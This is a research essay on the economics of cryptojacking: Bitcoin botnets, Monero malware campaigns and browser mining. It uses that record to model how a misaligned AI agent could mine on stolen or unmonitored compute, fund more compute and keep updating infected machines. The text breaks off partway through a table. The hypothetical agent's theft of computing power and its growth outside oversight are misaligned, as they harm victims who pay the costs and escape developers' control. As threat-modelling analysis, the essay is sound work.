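# Cryptojacking as evidence on how a rogue AI agent could turn stolen computing power into money

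## How computing power becomes cryptocurrency

Cryptojacking is the use of someone else's computer, without permission, to mine cryptocurrency. The practice is almost as old as Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, which appeared in 2009. *SoK* (Tekiner, Acar and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, lists victims including YouTube's viewers, the US Department of Defense, an Italian bank and a Russian nuclear weapons centre, where scientists faced arrest for putting mining software on the servers. Criminals like cryptojacking because a computer that mines produces money directly, whereas a stolen password or card number has to be sold or used first. *Botcoin* (Huang, Dharmdasani, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2014), the first large-scale study of Bitcoin mining by botnets (groups of infected computers controlled by one operator), called it "printing money".

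That record bears on what a misaligned AI agent could gain from unmonitored compute. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out its own actions, and it is misaligned if it acts on its own towards ends its developers and users did not intend. Unmonitored compute is computing power whose use nobody responsible is watching. Such an agent might use it to run more copies of itself or to make money, as human thieves have done with other people's computers for some fifteen years. An agent need not behave as they did, but the arithmetic of mining is the same for anyone.

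### Proof of work

A cryptocurrency keeps its accounts in a public ledger, called the blockchain, and has no central bank issuing it. Many computers copy the ledger and extend it by one batch of payments, or block, at a time. Bitcoin and many later currencies use proof of work to decide which computer adds the next block. Computers race by repeating a calculation, and the winner earns new coins.

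The calculation relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a number that nobody can predict without computing it. *Using Crypto-currencies to Measure Financial Activities* (Huang, 2017), a doctoral thesis that reprints the botnet study, describes the steps for Bitcoin. A miner's software gathers waiting payments into a candidate block and adds a payment of new coins to the miner's own address. It then adds an arbitrary number, computes the hash of the result, and compares the hash with a target that is the same for everyone on the network. If the hash is above the target, the software tries another number. If the hash is at or below the target, the miner announces the block. Other computers check the hash with a single calculation, and the miner keeps the new coins and any fees attached to the payments. If another miner finds a valid block first, the miner earns nothing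 for its earlier tries and starts again on the next block.

Finding a winning number takes brute force. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) illustrates the difficulty with a hash that must begin with a certain number of binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the expected number of tries, so ten zeros take about a thousand tries on average and forty take about a trillion.

A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the network's total hash rate, the number of these calculations made per second. In late 2013, by Huang's figures, an average desktop computer made 2 million to 10 million calculations a second, while the Bitcoin network, by then full of specialised mining chips, made about 6,000 trillion. A desktop at the top of that range could expect less than 0.0000002% of the new coins.

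The network's software also adjusts the target, making it harder to hit when more computers join and blocks start to arrive too quickly, and easier when computers leave. In Bitcoin, these adjustments are meant to produce one block every ten minutes. Extra computing power therefore affects who receives the coins but has little effect on how many are issued.

### Mining pools and payouts

A small miner working alone is very unlikely to earn anything. Huang calculated that at the mining difficulty of August 2017, a desktop computer would need more than 100,000 centuries to win a single Bitcoin block, and a top specialised machine would need nine years. Almost everyone with modest equipment therefore joins a mining pool, a service that combines many miners' work and pays each a share of the coins earned.

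A pool measures each member's work by setting a second target that is easier to hit than the network's. A member's computer hits the easy target every few minutes, and each hit counts as a "share". Now and then one of those hits also meets the network's target, so the pool wins a block and divides the reward according to the shares. Eskandari, Leoutsarakos and colleagues (2018) point out in *A first look at browser-based cryptojacking* that a pool cannot raise what its members earn on average. It replaces rare, large payments with small, regular ones, which matters a good deal to someone with ten thousand weak machines that may each be switched off or cleaned up next week.

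Many pools ask for a username and password, but Huang found some that ask only for a wallet address, the string of characters to which the network sends coins. Any person or program can create an address and use it to receive and hold coins without an approved account, which makes the coins a permissionless currency. A bank, by contrast, would want to identify its customer before the first payment arrived. To turn the coins into dollars, a miner usually needs an account at an exchange, a marketplace where people trade cryptocurrencies for other assets. Tekiner and colleagues note that a thief can also spend the coins directly with anyone who accepts them.

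### What a miner earns

Four quantities fix a miner's income from new coins:

**daily income = (miner's hash rate ÷ network's hash rate) × coins issued per day × price of a coin × (1 − pool's fee)**

Cryptojackers have favoured Monero (XMR) for years. Its developers designed the cryptocurrency to be mined on ordinary processors and to hide who pays whom. According to the Monero project's technical specifications, miners earn 0.6 XMR per block and the network adds a block every two minutes, which comes to 720 blocks and 432 XMR a day. A miner with 1% of the network's hash rate can expect 4.32 XMR a day before fees, or about 4.28 after a pool fee of, say, 1%.

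The price is much less steady than the issuance. Belov (2026), in *Monero’s Delisting Nightmare Continues*, reported that XMR fell from $525.36 to $446.54 in under five hours on 26 November 2026, after KuCoin, the exchange with the most XMR trading, announced that it would delist the coin. The price had fallen further earlier in the year, from a January high of $798 to about $332 on 8 July, according to wallstreetONLINE's *Monero Prognose im Juli 2026 nach dem FCMP++-Upgrade* (2026). At those prices, the same 432 coins would be worth the following rounded sums, before pool fees.

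| Date in 2026 | Price of 1 XMR | Daily income with 1% of the network | Value of all new coins per day | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January high | $798 | $3,450 | $345,000 | wallstreetONLINE |
| 8 July | $332 | $1,430 | $143,000 | wallstreetONLINE |
| 26 November, before the fall | $525.36 | $2,270 | $227,000 | Belov |
| 26 November, after the fall | $446.54 | $1,930 | $193,000 | Belov |

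The fourth column is an upper limit on what all Monero miners together can earn from new coins. At the last of those prices, it was about $193,000 a day, or some $70 million over a year, shared among all miners, honest or not. Stealing more computers does not raise that limit. A newcomer with as much computing power as all existing miners combined would collect half the coins, and one with nine times as much would collect nine tenths, so each additional machine earns less than the one before. A sudden flood of new machines could exceed the limit slightly for a short time. Monero's software resets the difficulty after every block based on the last 720 blocks, about a day's worth, so coins could be minted a little faster than normal until the difficulty caught up.

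The ceiling excludes transaction fees, which miners collect along with new coins, and the issuance of other currencies, of which Huang counted more than 1,400 in 2017. For somebody holding a large number of everyday computers, Monero's ceiling is the relevant one, because specialised hardware dominates Bitcoin and Tekiner and colleagues describe Monero as the only major cryptocurrency designed specifically to favour ordinary processors. The coin's design will not reduce that ceiling to zero, because Monero's developers gave the 0.6 XMR reward no end date so that miners would always have a reason to take part.

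### Why mining pays a thief

According to the security company Trend Micro, mining is profitable only while the coins sell for more than the electricity and equipment cost, unless the miner cheats by using somebody else's. Competition keeps honest miners' margins thin. Whenever mining looks profitable, more people start mining, and everyone's share of a fixed number of coins shrinks until the least efficient miners lose money.

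Mining Bitcoin on an ordinary computer stopped covering the cost of electricity long ago. Huang calculated a miner's daily income by multiplying the number of calculations a machine makes in a day by the bitcoins expected per calculation and the exchange rate. At the prices and difficulty of 30 November 2013, a cheap computer earned about 0.3 cents a day, enough to run a 60-watt load for half an hour if electricity costs ten cents a kilowatt-hour. An owner would lose money by mining, but someone who had infected 10,000 such computers would earn about $31 a day without paying for the electricity.

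Stealing computing power also costs money. Huang cites prices of $5 to $10 per thousand for compromised computers in Asia at the time, and says much less is known about what operators spent on software, servers and daily upkeep. He therefore separates two situations. In one, mining earns enough to justify building a botnet for that purpose alone. In the other, the operator already has a botnet for sending spam or faking clicks on advertisements, and mining only has to cover the small extra effort of adding it. Mining needs to earn far less in the second situation, because spam and fake clicks leave most of a computer's processing capacity idle. The same would be true for an AI agent that had taken over machines for some other purpose.

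The cost ratio is the victim's loss divided by the thief's earnings from the same computing power. Huang found that for some Bitcoin botnets, victims' energy costs were at least twice the botnets' revenue, a cost ratio of at least 2. That figure counts only electricity, and Eskandari and colleagues add slower performance and faster wear on the victim's device, which are harder to price.

A high ratio does not deter the thief, because someone else is paying. But it can make the theft easier to notice, since people check their bills. At a ratio of 2, a thief who wants to make $1,000 has to add $2,000 to other people's bills.

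### Where the computing power comes from

Thieves have drawn on three main supplies.

- **Infected machines:** malicious software, often packaged inside a program the victim meant to install, mines in the background on a home computer or a company's server.
- **Web visitors:** a script in a web page can mine on a visitor's processor for as long as the page stays open, though the sums can be tiny, as when Eskandari and colleagues traced 105,580 visits, averaging 24 seconds each, that earned one operator $7.69 in about three months.
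- **Cloud accounts:** Microsoft describes intruders who use stolen cloud credentials, the passwords or keys that let their holder rent computers on an account, to create large amounts of new computing power and set it mining at the account holder's expense.

### Whether the money buys more computers

A human thief can simply keep the money, but the more serious possibility with an AI agent is a resource loop, in which computing power earns money that pays for more computing power. If each round earned more than it cost, an agent that started with a few stolen machines could keep adding computing power without stealing any more.

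Mining is a poor way for an agent to fund its own growth, because while the cost ratio stays above 1, it can keep expanding its mining only by stealing more computing power. Suppose an agent mines on $1,000 worth of stolen computing power at a cost ratio of 2, which yields $500 in coins. If it spends the $500 renting computers at the price the victim was paying and mines on those, it gets $250, then $125 in the next round, and so on. All the computing power it ever buys this way adds up to $1,000 worth, the same amount it stole. To grow without further theft, the agent would need either computers cheap enough to mine on at a profit, or some other work for them that earned more than the rent.

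## 2009–2014: Botnets mine Bitcoin until specialised chips price them out

### The fear that stolen electricity would win

In 2008, before the first bitcoin existed, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, presented the design on a cryptography mailing list, and a reader objected that criminals routinely controlled 100,000 computers or more. Nakamoto replied in *Bitcoin P2P e-cash paper* (2008) that small botnets could make money by mining like everyone else, which would make the network harder for any single attacker to overpower and might reduce spam. Hal Finney, whose message Nakamoto quoted in *Bitcoin v0.1 released*, thought that people would guard their computers better once the computers could earn money, because they would notice a botnet taking the earnings.

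Philipp Güring and Ian Grigg expected something much worse. In *Bitcoin & Gresham's Law*, Güring and Grigg (2011) argued that miners who stole their electricity would drive out those who paid for it. They started from the condition for honest mining to pay, at a time when each block brought 50 new bitcoins:

**number of miners × electricity cost per miner per ten minutes < 50 × price of a bitcoin**

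If each miner ran a 200-watt machine and paid about 12 cents a kilowatt-hour for electricity, a bitcoin price of $1 could support up to 12,469 miners, and a price of $20 up to 249,377. Competition would keep the number of miners near that limit.

Botnet operators upset this balance because their victims pay for the electricity. Güring and Grigg imagined an operator with 100,000 infected computers and a bitcoin price that could support 37,500 miners. If the operator set 20,000 of the computers mining, there would be room for only 17,500 honest miners. If the operator used more than 37,500, no honest miner could cover the cost of electricity. A careful criminal might stop at 1% of the market to avoid spoiling it, but nobody could keep out other criminals who wanted the same easy money. Botnets would eventually do all the mining. Honest users would then leave, the police would treat every bitcoin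 as the proceeds of crime, and the currency would collapse. The title refers to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good.

Güring and Grigg cited figures that made this look plausible in 2011. Five botnets had more than a million computers each. Renting about 100,000 infected computers cost $200 to $400 a day, while a botnet could earn an estimated $3,000 to $5,000 a day by mining.

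### What the botnets earned

Botnets mined Bitcoin, but there is little sign that they ever came close to taking over. The best evidence is *Botcoin*, which covers December 2011 to November 2013. Bitcoin's ledger is public but lists addresses instead of names, so Huang and his co-authors first had to work out which addresses belonged to botnets.

The researchers ran malicious programs in a closed test environment, searched databases of other people's test runs, and found more than 2,000 programs that connected to mining pools. They used the programs or their network traffic to recover the account names or addresses that the pools paid. When they had only an account name, they asked the pool's operator for the matching address, and some operators provided it for accounts they already suspected.

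The researchers then looked up the addresses in the ledger and counted only payments they could recognise as coming from a pool, to keep income from other crimes out of the total. They also grouped addresses that had jointly funded a payment, since one person normally controls all such addresses.

| Operation | Active | Bitcoins mined | Value when paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLoad.asia | Dec 2011 – Jun 2013 | about 10,000 | about $10,000 |
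| BMControl | May 2012 – May 2013 | 3,097 | $46,301 |
| Fareit | Apr – Nov 2013 | 265 | $30,448 |
| Some 80 small operations | Dec 2011 – Nov 2013 | 539 | $17,166 |
| FeodalCash | May – Nov 2013 | 168 | $15,941 |
| ZeroAccess (one account) | Dec 2011 – Nov 2013 | 486 | $8,291 |
| HitmanUK | Mar – Nov 2013 | 4 | $362 |

The DLoad.asia figures are based on a pool operator's rough estimate. The other rows add up to the study's totals of about 4,500 bitcoins and $118,000. According to pool operators, two more botnets earned about 420 bitcoins between them, but Huang could not date the payments well enough to value them in dollars. The traced operations together never received more than 0.4% of a day's new bitcoins.

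This was a poor return on hundreds of thousands of infected computers, when spam and click fraud were earning criminals millions of dollars. FeodalCash paid other criminals a share of the proceeds for installing its mining software. Krebs on Security (2013) counted at least 238 of these affiliates, so the scheme's total income averaged at most about $67 per affiliate, before the organisers took their cut.

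The operators would have made far more by holding their coins. At the 30 November 2013 price of about $1,100, the 4,500 bitcoins were worth nearly $5 million, but most operators had moved their coins to exchanges within days or weeks. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers, concluded in UC San Diego's *Using stolen computer processing cycles to mine Bitcoin* that the operators were not Bitcoin enthusiasts who had turned to crime.

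Pools could have stopped some of this mining, since many botnets used public pools openly. When one pool blocked the HitmanUK botnet's account, the botnet's operator flooded the pool's server with traffic and stopped everyone from mining there for several hours. The pool then restored the account. According to UC San Diego researchers, pool operators rarely exposed botnets because they feared such reprisals.

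The true total could be much higher than $118,000. About a quarter of the programs connected to private servers, where outsiders could seldom measure the income. The researchers also found 29 addresses at one public pool that had earned 332 bitcoins between them. The grouping method linked these to more than 600,000 other addresses, which had received over 30,000 bitcoins from mining. Huang suspected that major botnets had mined some of these bitcoins, but left the question to others. If a quarter of them came from botnets, the total in bitcoins would more than double.

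### Why ZeroAccess stopped mining

ZeroAccess was one of the largest botnets of its time. Symantec, a security company, estimated that the botnet had about 1.9 million active computers in August 2013. Its main business was click fraud, which means faking the clicks that advertisers pay for.

In slides for a security conference, Wyke (2013) compared income from mining with income from click fraud. If 500,000 of the computers mined at full speed, they could earn about $645 a day with bitcoin at $10, or $12,891 a day with bitcoin at $200. Wyke put click fraud at $90,000 to $200,000 a day, so even the higher mining figure was about a seventh of the lowest click-fraud figure.

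The botnet's developers switched off mining in the spring of 2013, according to CoinDesk (2013). The account that Huang traced was still mining very slowly that November, perhaps on computers that had missed the change. Wyke suggested three possible reasons for the decision: bitcoin's unstable price, the difficulty of turning it into cash, and unwanted attention. The second is the least convincing, because Huang found that the traced account had sent over 90% of its mining income to an exchange, typically within about a week.

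The difference in income may be enough to explain this. Click fraud leaves most of a processor idle, but Huang notes that a ZeroAccess computer could be set either to mine or to fake clicks, not both. A computer that mined therefore earned nothing from advertisements.

Symantec later estimated what mining on this scale would cost the victims by infecting some old office computers and measuring their electricity use. A computer drew 136 watts when mining and 60 when idle, and would have earned the botnet's operators 41 cents a year. Across the botnet's 1.9 million computers, this came to $560,887 a day in extra electricity for $2,165 a day in bitcoin. The calculation assumed that every computer was as old as the test machines and mined around the clock. By CoinDesk's account, the operators had already stopped mining, so the $560,887 is not a measure of what victims actually lost.

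### Mining by insiders

Some people who mined on others' computers already had permission to use them for something else. E-Sports Entertainment (ESEA) sold anti-cheat software for online games such as Counter-Strike. The software gave the company full control of its customers' computers, and in April 2013 the software also began mining bitcoins on their graphics cards.

The New Jersey Attorney General's *Complaint* alleged that a programmer wrote the mining code under a co-founder's supervision, ran it from 12 to 30 April, and paid the proceeds into his own bank account. ESEA blamed a rogue programmer. The company and the co-founder denied the allegations but agreed to a $1 million settlement. ESEA had to pay $325,000 of that, according to GameSpot's *E-Sports Entertainment agrees on settlement with the state of New Jersey*.

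The co-founder said the mining had brought in $3,602.21, and the state said it had involved more than 14,000 computers. That is about 26 cents per computer, even though these were gamers' machines with better graphics cards than most. The complaint gives no figure for the customers' electricity costs, so they can't be compared with the mining revenue.

A researcher with access to much larger computers did not do much better. The US National Science Foundation's Office of Inspector General told Congress in March 2014 that the researcher had used over $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoins valued at $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher said he had been testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests.

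According to the office's *Closeout Memorandum*, the researcher mined about 78 bitcoins at a cost of more than $152,000, or roughly $1,950 per coin. Investigators did not find enough evidence of unauthorised access to prosecute, because the researcher had a legitimate account. He accepted a voluntary exclusion and community service.

### What each stolen dollar cost the victims

Four estimates from these years give both the victims' loss and the thief's income.

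| Case | Victims' loss | Thief's income | Cost ratio | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMControl, one year | $65,043 | $46,301 | 1.4 | Huang |
| ZeroAccess, one account for one year | $19,710 | $8,291 | 2.4 | Huang |
| Supercomputers | over $150,000 | $8,000–$10,000 | at least 15–19 | NSF Office of Inspector General |
| ZeroAccess, modelled for one day | $560,887 | $2,165 | 259 | Symantec |

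The two ZeroAccess ratios differ by a factor of about 110, and three differences in their inputs explain nearly all of it. Symantec's old computers used about seven times as much electricity per calculation as the 30-watt processor Huang assumed. Symantec also priced electricity at 16.2 cents a kilowatt-hour, against Huang's 10 cents. Finally, a given number of calculations earned only about a tenth as much when Symantec ran its test as it had on average over the year Huang used.

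The ratio depends on how efficient the infected computers are and how much the network pays for their work. The number of computers does not affect the ratio, because adding more multiplies the loss and the income equally.

The supercomputer ratio counts the full value of the computing time as the loss, not just the electricity, as in the later thefts from cloud accounts, where the victim pays the full rental price. The ratio also depends heavily on the date. At November 2013's price of $1,100, the same 78 bitcoins would have been worth about $86,000, and the ratio would have fallen to about 1.8.

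### Specialised chips

Güring and Grigg's argument failed because they treated an infected computer as equal to an honest miner's machine. By Huang's figures, a low-end computer made about 4 million calculations a second and a top graphics card about 500 million, so a botnet of 100,000 low-end computers could calculate no faster than 800 such cards. This helps to explain why the traced botnets' share was already tiny in 2012.

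Companies then began selling application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips that performed only Bitcoin's calculation. By 2017, according to Huang, one ASIC machine could make 13 trillion calculations a second. That matches the output of 3.25 million low-end computers, well over the number Symantec had counted in all of ZeroAccess.

Free electricity could not make up for such a difference. Güring and Grigg were right that electricity costs would never force botnets to stop. But to push honest miners out, botnets had to supply a large part of the network's total hash rate, and the chips raised that total far above what botnets could match. In *Gresham's Law thesis is back* (Financial Cryptography, 2019), Grigg gave specialised chips as the accepted reason the takeover never happened, though he also mentioned anecdotal accounts of a lot of criminal mining in late 2011 and 2012.

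The new chips also reduced what each infected computer earned by shrinking its share of a fixed supply of coins. The price of bitcoin rose about a hundredfold during the two years that *Botcoin* covers. Yet income per calculation was at a record low at the end of November 2013, when the price was near its peak. It was close to a tenth of its previous lows in October 2011 and December 2012.

Botnet earnings continued to fall into 2014. According to UC San Diego's figures, a botnet of 10,000 low-end computers could earn $31 a day at the end of November 2013, but less than $10 by late February. Bitcoin's price had dropped to $618, which alone would have reduced earnings to about $17 a day. New competition caused the rest of the decline.

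Infected computers cost half a cent to a cent each. Through most of 2012, a low-end machine earned more than a cent a day from mining, so it paid for itself within a day or two. Once earnings fell below a tenth of a cent a day, that took at least five to ten days. Mining then barely justified buying infected computers, because a typical infection lasted only about a week, judging from Huang's data.

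The infected computers lost their value for mining Bitcoin, although they ran as fast as before, because other people had started using specialised chips that did the same work much better. A misaligned agent with a million stolen office computers would face the same problem with any work that others could do on better hardware. The computers would be worth more if the agent could find work for which no better hardware existed.

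Some botnet operators switched to Litecoin, a currency based on Bitcoin's code but with a different calculation that suited ordinary processors better. Huang found a clear rise in Litecoin-mining malware from April 2013. BMControl's operators, who were among those who switched, earned 453 litecoins between April and August, worth about $900.

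## 2014–2019: Monero makes ordinary computers and web browsers worth stealing

Stolen office computers could mine Monero, and specialised chips could not easily take over that work. Monero launched in April 2014, just as Bitcoin mining was ceasing to earn back the price of an infected computer. Over the next five years, criminals earned far more from Monero than the traced Bitcoin botnets ever had, at first through malware and later also through scripts in web pages.

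### A calculation that needs memory

Bitcoin mining depends almost entirely on raw calculating speed, which suits single-purpose chips. Monero's original hash function, CryptoNight, also depends on memory. Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues explain in *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) that a computer has to read and write all over a 2-megabyte region of memory for each attempt. An ordinary processor does this quickly because it has a few megabytes of very fast memory, called cache, beside its cores. A graphics card's memory is slower than that cache, as Eskandari and colleagues point out, so graphics cards lose much of their usual advantage.

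Musch and colleagues timed several processors on this calculation. An Intel workstation chip computed 149 hashes a second, a desktop chip 115, Apple's A11 phone chip 35, and a cheap phone chip with only 2 megabytes of cache 12. The fastest chip was about 12 times as fast as the slowest, whereas in Bitcoin mining, specialised machines were millions of times as fast as ordinary computers.

The memory requirement made a specialised Monero chip harder to build, but not impossible. Monero's developers therefore changed the algorithm from time to time, so that chips designed for the old version became useless. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) records three such changes, in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019. According to Tekiner and colleagues, a later algorithm, RandomX, completely prevented mining with specialised chips.

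### Why thieves moved to Monero

Unlike Bitcoin's ledger, Monero's conceals the payer, the recipient and the amount. Among other tools, it uses ring signatures, which prove that somebody in a group authorised a payment without revealing who. Eskandari and colleagues noted that researchers had found this concealment weaker than advertised, but nobody could simply follow Monero from address to address as Huang had followed bitcoins.

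Monero's secrecy probably attracted operators less than the fact that ordinary computers could mine it. BMControl's operators had switched to Litecoin in 2013 although its ledger was as open as Bitcoin's, which suggests that they mainly wanted a coin their machines could still mine. Mining Bitcoin on stolen computers no longer earned much. When Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil looked up the Bitcoin addresses they had found in malware, the pools they could check had paid those addresses less than $5,000 in total.

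Criminals switched quickly from Bitcoin to Monero. Among the malware programs in which the two researchers found a wallet, 281 of those that first appeared in 2014 mined Monero and 223 mined Bitcoin. For 2017, the figures were about 31,000 and 3,800. Monero's rising price helped. *Truth in Web Mining* (Papadopoulos, Ilia and Markatos, 2018) reports that it went from $13 to $300 during 2017. Newcomers also needed little skill, because criminal forums sold encrypted Monero miners for $35 on average.

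### From a malicious program to a payment

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil carried out the largest study of mining malware up to that time. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019. They kept the executable programs that showed signs of mining and that, with few exceptions, at least ten antivirus products had flagged. About a million miners remained, along with 213,000 supporting programs such as installers.
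2. They examined the files and the records of test runs to find the wallet address or other name that each miner gave to its pool. About 104,000 samples yielded 16,050 different names.
3. They grouped samples into campaigns if the samples shared a wallet, a parent program, a download server or some other piece of infrastructure. This produced more than 11,000 campaigns across all currencies.
4. They asked the main mining pools what each wallet had received, and kept asking for ten months, until April 2019.

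The fourth step worked despite Monero's secrecy because many mining pools published the total they had paid to each wallet, and anyone who knew a wallet's address could look it up.

The researchers found payments to 2,235 Monero campaigns, which had received 740,927 XMR between them. That was 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation.

A few operators took most of the money. The top ten campaigns received 441,305 XMR, or 60% of the total, and one of them, which the researchers named Freebuf, received 163,756 XMR. The other 2,225 campaigns averaged 135 XMR each, and most got much less. According to the paper's text, 99% of campaigns received less than 100 XMR, but in its breakdown the figure is 2,013 out of 2,235, or 90%. At the study's average price of $54, 100 XMR was worth $5,400.

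Campaigns that earned more tended to last longer. Of the fifteen that mined more than 10,000 XMR, over half ran for four years, while about 70% of those that mined less than 100 XMR lasted less than a year. Producing many versions of the malware mattered less. One campaign mined 23,300 XMR with only six known versions, so it had either infected many machines with each or kept other versions hidden from antivirus companies.

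The true total is probably higher than 741,000 XMR, because the study could not count income from malware that antivirus products had missed or from minergate, a pool that published no payment figures. The researchers found 4,980 email addresses mining at minergate. The total may also include coins that criminals mined on their own computers with the same wallets, but this amount seems unlikely to be large.

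### How much the coins were worth

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil valued the 741,000 XMR at $58 million. They used the exchange rate on the day of each payment where they knew the date, and $54 a coin where they did not. The dollar figures for single campaigns can look odd because the average price per coin differs between campaigns.

| Campaign | XMR mined | Estimated value | Average value per coin |
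|---|---|---|---|
| Freebuf | 163,756 | $20 million | $122 |
| No. 268 | 42,069 | $323,000 | $7.70 |
| No. 102 | 32,886 | $53,000 | $1.60 |
| No. 3311 | 22,520 | $4.8 million | $212 |

Campaign 102 mined about 50% more coins than campaign 3311, but its coins are valued at only about one-ninetieth as much. Campaign 102 began in 2014, when a coin cost very little, while campaign 3311 began in mid-2016, shortly before the price rose sharply. If the operator of campaign 102 had kept the coins until the end of 2017, they would have been worth nearly $10 million. Outsiders don't know whether he did, because Monero's ledger does not show when anyone sold.

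The same uncertainty affects the overall figure. The security company Palo Alto Networks estimated in 2018 that criminals had mined $175 million worth of Monero, three times the later academic figure. Both estimates could reflect the same amount of mining, because the 741,000 XMR would be worth $175 million at $236 a coin, close to the $225 price that Musch and colleagues used in May 2018. The same coins would be worth about $331 million at the $446.54 that Belov reported for 26 November 2026. The number of coins is therefore a better measure of what the thieves took, and the dollar figures should be treated as a range.

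Even the lowest of these sums is far above the $118,000 that Huang's team traced to Bitcoin botnets. Over four and a half years, $58 million is a little over $1 million a month. But it was split among thousands of separate operations, and the average campaign outside the top ten made about $9,000 in total.

### When the algorithm changed

The changes that Monero's developers made to deter specialised chips also hurt criminals. An honest miner only had to download a new version of the mining program, but a criminal had to install it on every infected computer. Any computer still running the old version produced hashes that the network no longer accepted.

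Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil report that about 72% of campaigns stopped at the April 2018 change, 89% at the October 2018 change and 96% at the March 2019 change. Their breakdown by income suggests that these figures are cumulative shares of all 2,235 campaigns.

| XMR mined by campaign | Campaigns | Active after April 2018 | Active after October 2018 | Active after March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
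| Under 100 | 2,013 | 24.6% | 9.1% | 2.7% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 57.8% | 27.3% | 13.0% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 49.1% | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| All | 2,235 | 27.6% | 10.7% | 3.5% |

On this reading, the first figure includes campaigns that had ended long before April 2018 for other reasons, so the change stopped fewer than 72%. Of the campaigns still active after April, about 61% had become inactive by the time the October change took effect, and some of those would have stopped anyway. The price of Monero was falling for much of this period, which gave operators less reason to continue. Since the data end in April 2019, a few operators may just have been slow to update after the March change.

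Two campaigns the researchers followed closely give better evidence because the timing of the payments is visible. In September 2018 they reported the wallets of one campaign, Freebuf, to the largest pools. One pool banned two of the wallets, which had been receiving work from 5,352 and 8,099 internet addresses. Freebuf's operator moved to another pool, but the campaign's income fell nearly to nothing after the October change. A smaller campaign, USA-138, had earned roughly 7,000 XMR and used more than 13,000 internet addresses. It also had a wallet banned and changed pools, but it kept its miners up to date and was still being paid after October.

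The difference between them was how easily they could update their miners. Many criminals had no botnet of their own and paid a botnet's owner a fee per computer to install their miner. They had to pay again whenever the algorithm changed. An operator who stayed connected to the infected computers could send them the new version at little cost. Four samples in the collection first appeared in 2012 and 2013, before Monero existed, and later mined it because they could download new parts after infecting a computer.

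An AI agent that can update its own software would escape only some of this. The main obstacle was delivering the update to thousands of other people's computers, not writing it, since many campaigns used free mining programs that honest miners used too. An agent that had kept a connection to its machines could send an update within minutes, and it would not neglect a campaign because $5,000 was too little to justify the work. Many small operators may have given up for that reason, so the survival figures above are probably too low for an agent with working connections. They remain a fair guide for one that has bought one-off installations or lost contact with its machines. Each update also gives defenders another file and another burst of traffic to notice.

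An outdated miner uses as much electricity as a working one, so victims whose infected machines missed the update kept paying as much for electricity as before, even though the thief no longer earned anything from those machines.

### Coinhive and mining in web pages

Browser mining began with Bitcoin in 2011, when a service called Bitcoin Plus offered it as a replacement for advertisements, but specialised chips soon made it pointless. Monero revived the idea. Browsers had also improved, and by 2017 they could keep a connection to a server open, run several tasks at once in the background, and execute compiled code almost as fast as an installed program.

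Coinhive combined these features in September 2017, after a trial on a German image board. A site's owner copied a few lines of code into a page, including a key that identified the owner's account. When somebody opened the page, their browser downloaded the miner and mined in Coinhive's pool for that account. Coinhive kept 30% of the Monero and paid out the rest. By default the script used all of the visitor's processing power, although owners could set it to use less.

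Coinhive did not require sites to ask visitors first, and within three days people had caught The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, mining without telling anyone. Hackers began adding the script to other people's sites. In October 2017 it turned up on PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. In February 2018 a single break-in at the maker of Browsealoud, a tool that reads web pages aloud, put the miner on some 4,200 sites at once, including the site of the UK's data protection regulator. Coinhive released a second version that asked for consent, but few sites used it.

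### How many sites mined

In an early count, Eskandari and colleagues searched the source code of web pages for the name of Coinhive's script. On 24 December 2017 they found it on 30,611 sites, compared with 1,131 for the nearest competitor. This method is quick, but it misses disguised scripts and counts scripts that never run. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 3 million front pages for 3,610 names and keywords associated with mining, and found matches on 107,511 sites.

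Hong, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *How You Get Shot in the Back*, looked for mining in pages' behavior rather than their contents. Their detector, CMTracker, opened each page in a browser and applied two tests. The first measured how much of the page's running time went on known hash functions. Among the 100 most popular sites, 99% spent less than half a percent of their time on hashing, so the researchers treated anything above 10% as mining. The second test was for scripts that disguised their function names. Because a miner repeats the same chain of function calls, CMTracker flagged a page if a background task spent more than 30% of its time on such a chain. The researchers then removed pages that appeared to ask for the visitor's agreement, checked 200 of the remaining sites by hand, and found no false alarms.

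In April 2018 they ran the detector on 853,936 pages and found 2,770 mining sites. Of these, 868 were among the 100,000 most popular sites, and the other 1,902 were sites that the popular ones linked to.

Musch and colleagues visited the front pages of the million most popular sites a month or so later. They first checked quickly for heavy processor use and typical mining technology, and found 4,627 suspicious sites. They then watched each one for another 30 seconds without touching the page, and counted it as a miner if one function kept using at least 10% of the processor. This left 1,939 active mining sites. Including sites with scripts that matched those of confirmed miners but were not running brought the total to 2,506.

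Hong's team found mining on 0.87% of the top 100,000 sites, but Musch's team found active mining on only 0.19% of the top million. *A Retrospective Analysis of User Exposure to (Illicit) Cryptocurrency Mining* (Holz, Perino and colleagues, 2020) compares the period's studies and explains that Hong's team counted links to outside sites as cases. Hong's team also looked beyond front pages, which can raise the rate. Another study that Holz and colleagues cite found mining on 0.07% of sites when it checked only front pages, and on 0.17% when it followed internal links.

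### What browser mining earned

Hong and colleagues estimated, without payment records, that the 2,770 sites made more than $59,000 a day. For each site, they multiplied the number of visits by the average length of a visit and by an assumed 50 hashes a second, then divided by the mining difficulty and multiplied by the value of a block's reward. They took the visit counts and average lengths from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates web traffic.

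Musch and colleagues used the same traffic service but reached a much lower figure, about $5.80 a day for an average site with 24,721 daily visitors who stayed about three minutes. That comes to about $11,200 a day for all 1,939 sites, less than a fifth of the other estimate.

| Study | Sites found | How it estimated income | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eskandari and colleagues | 30,611 | payments to one operator with 11,000 unused domains | $7.69 in three months |
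| Hong and colleagues | 2,770 | model based on visits | over $59,000 a day, or $21 a site |
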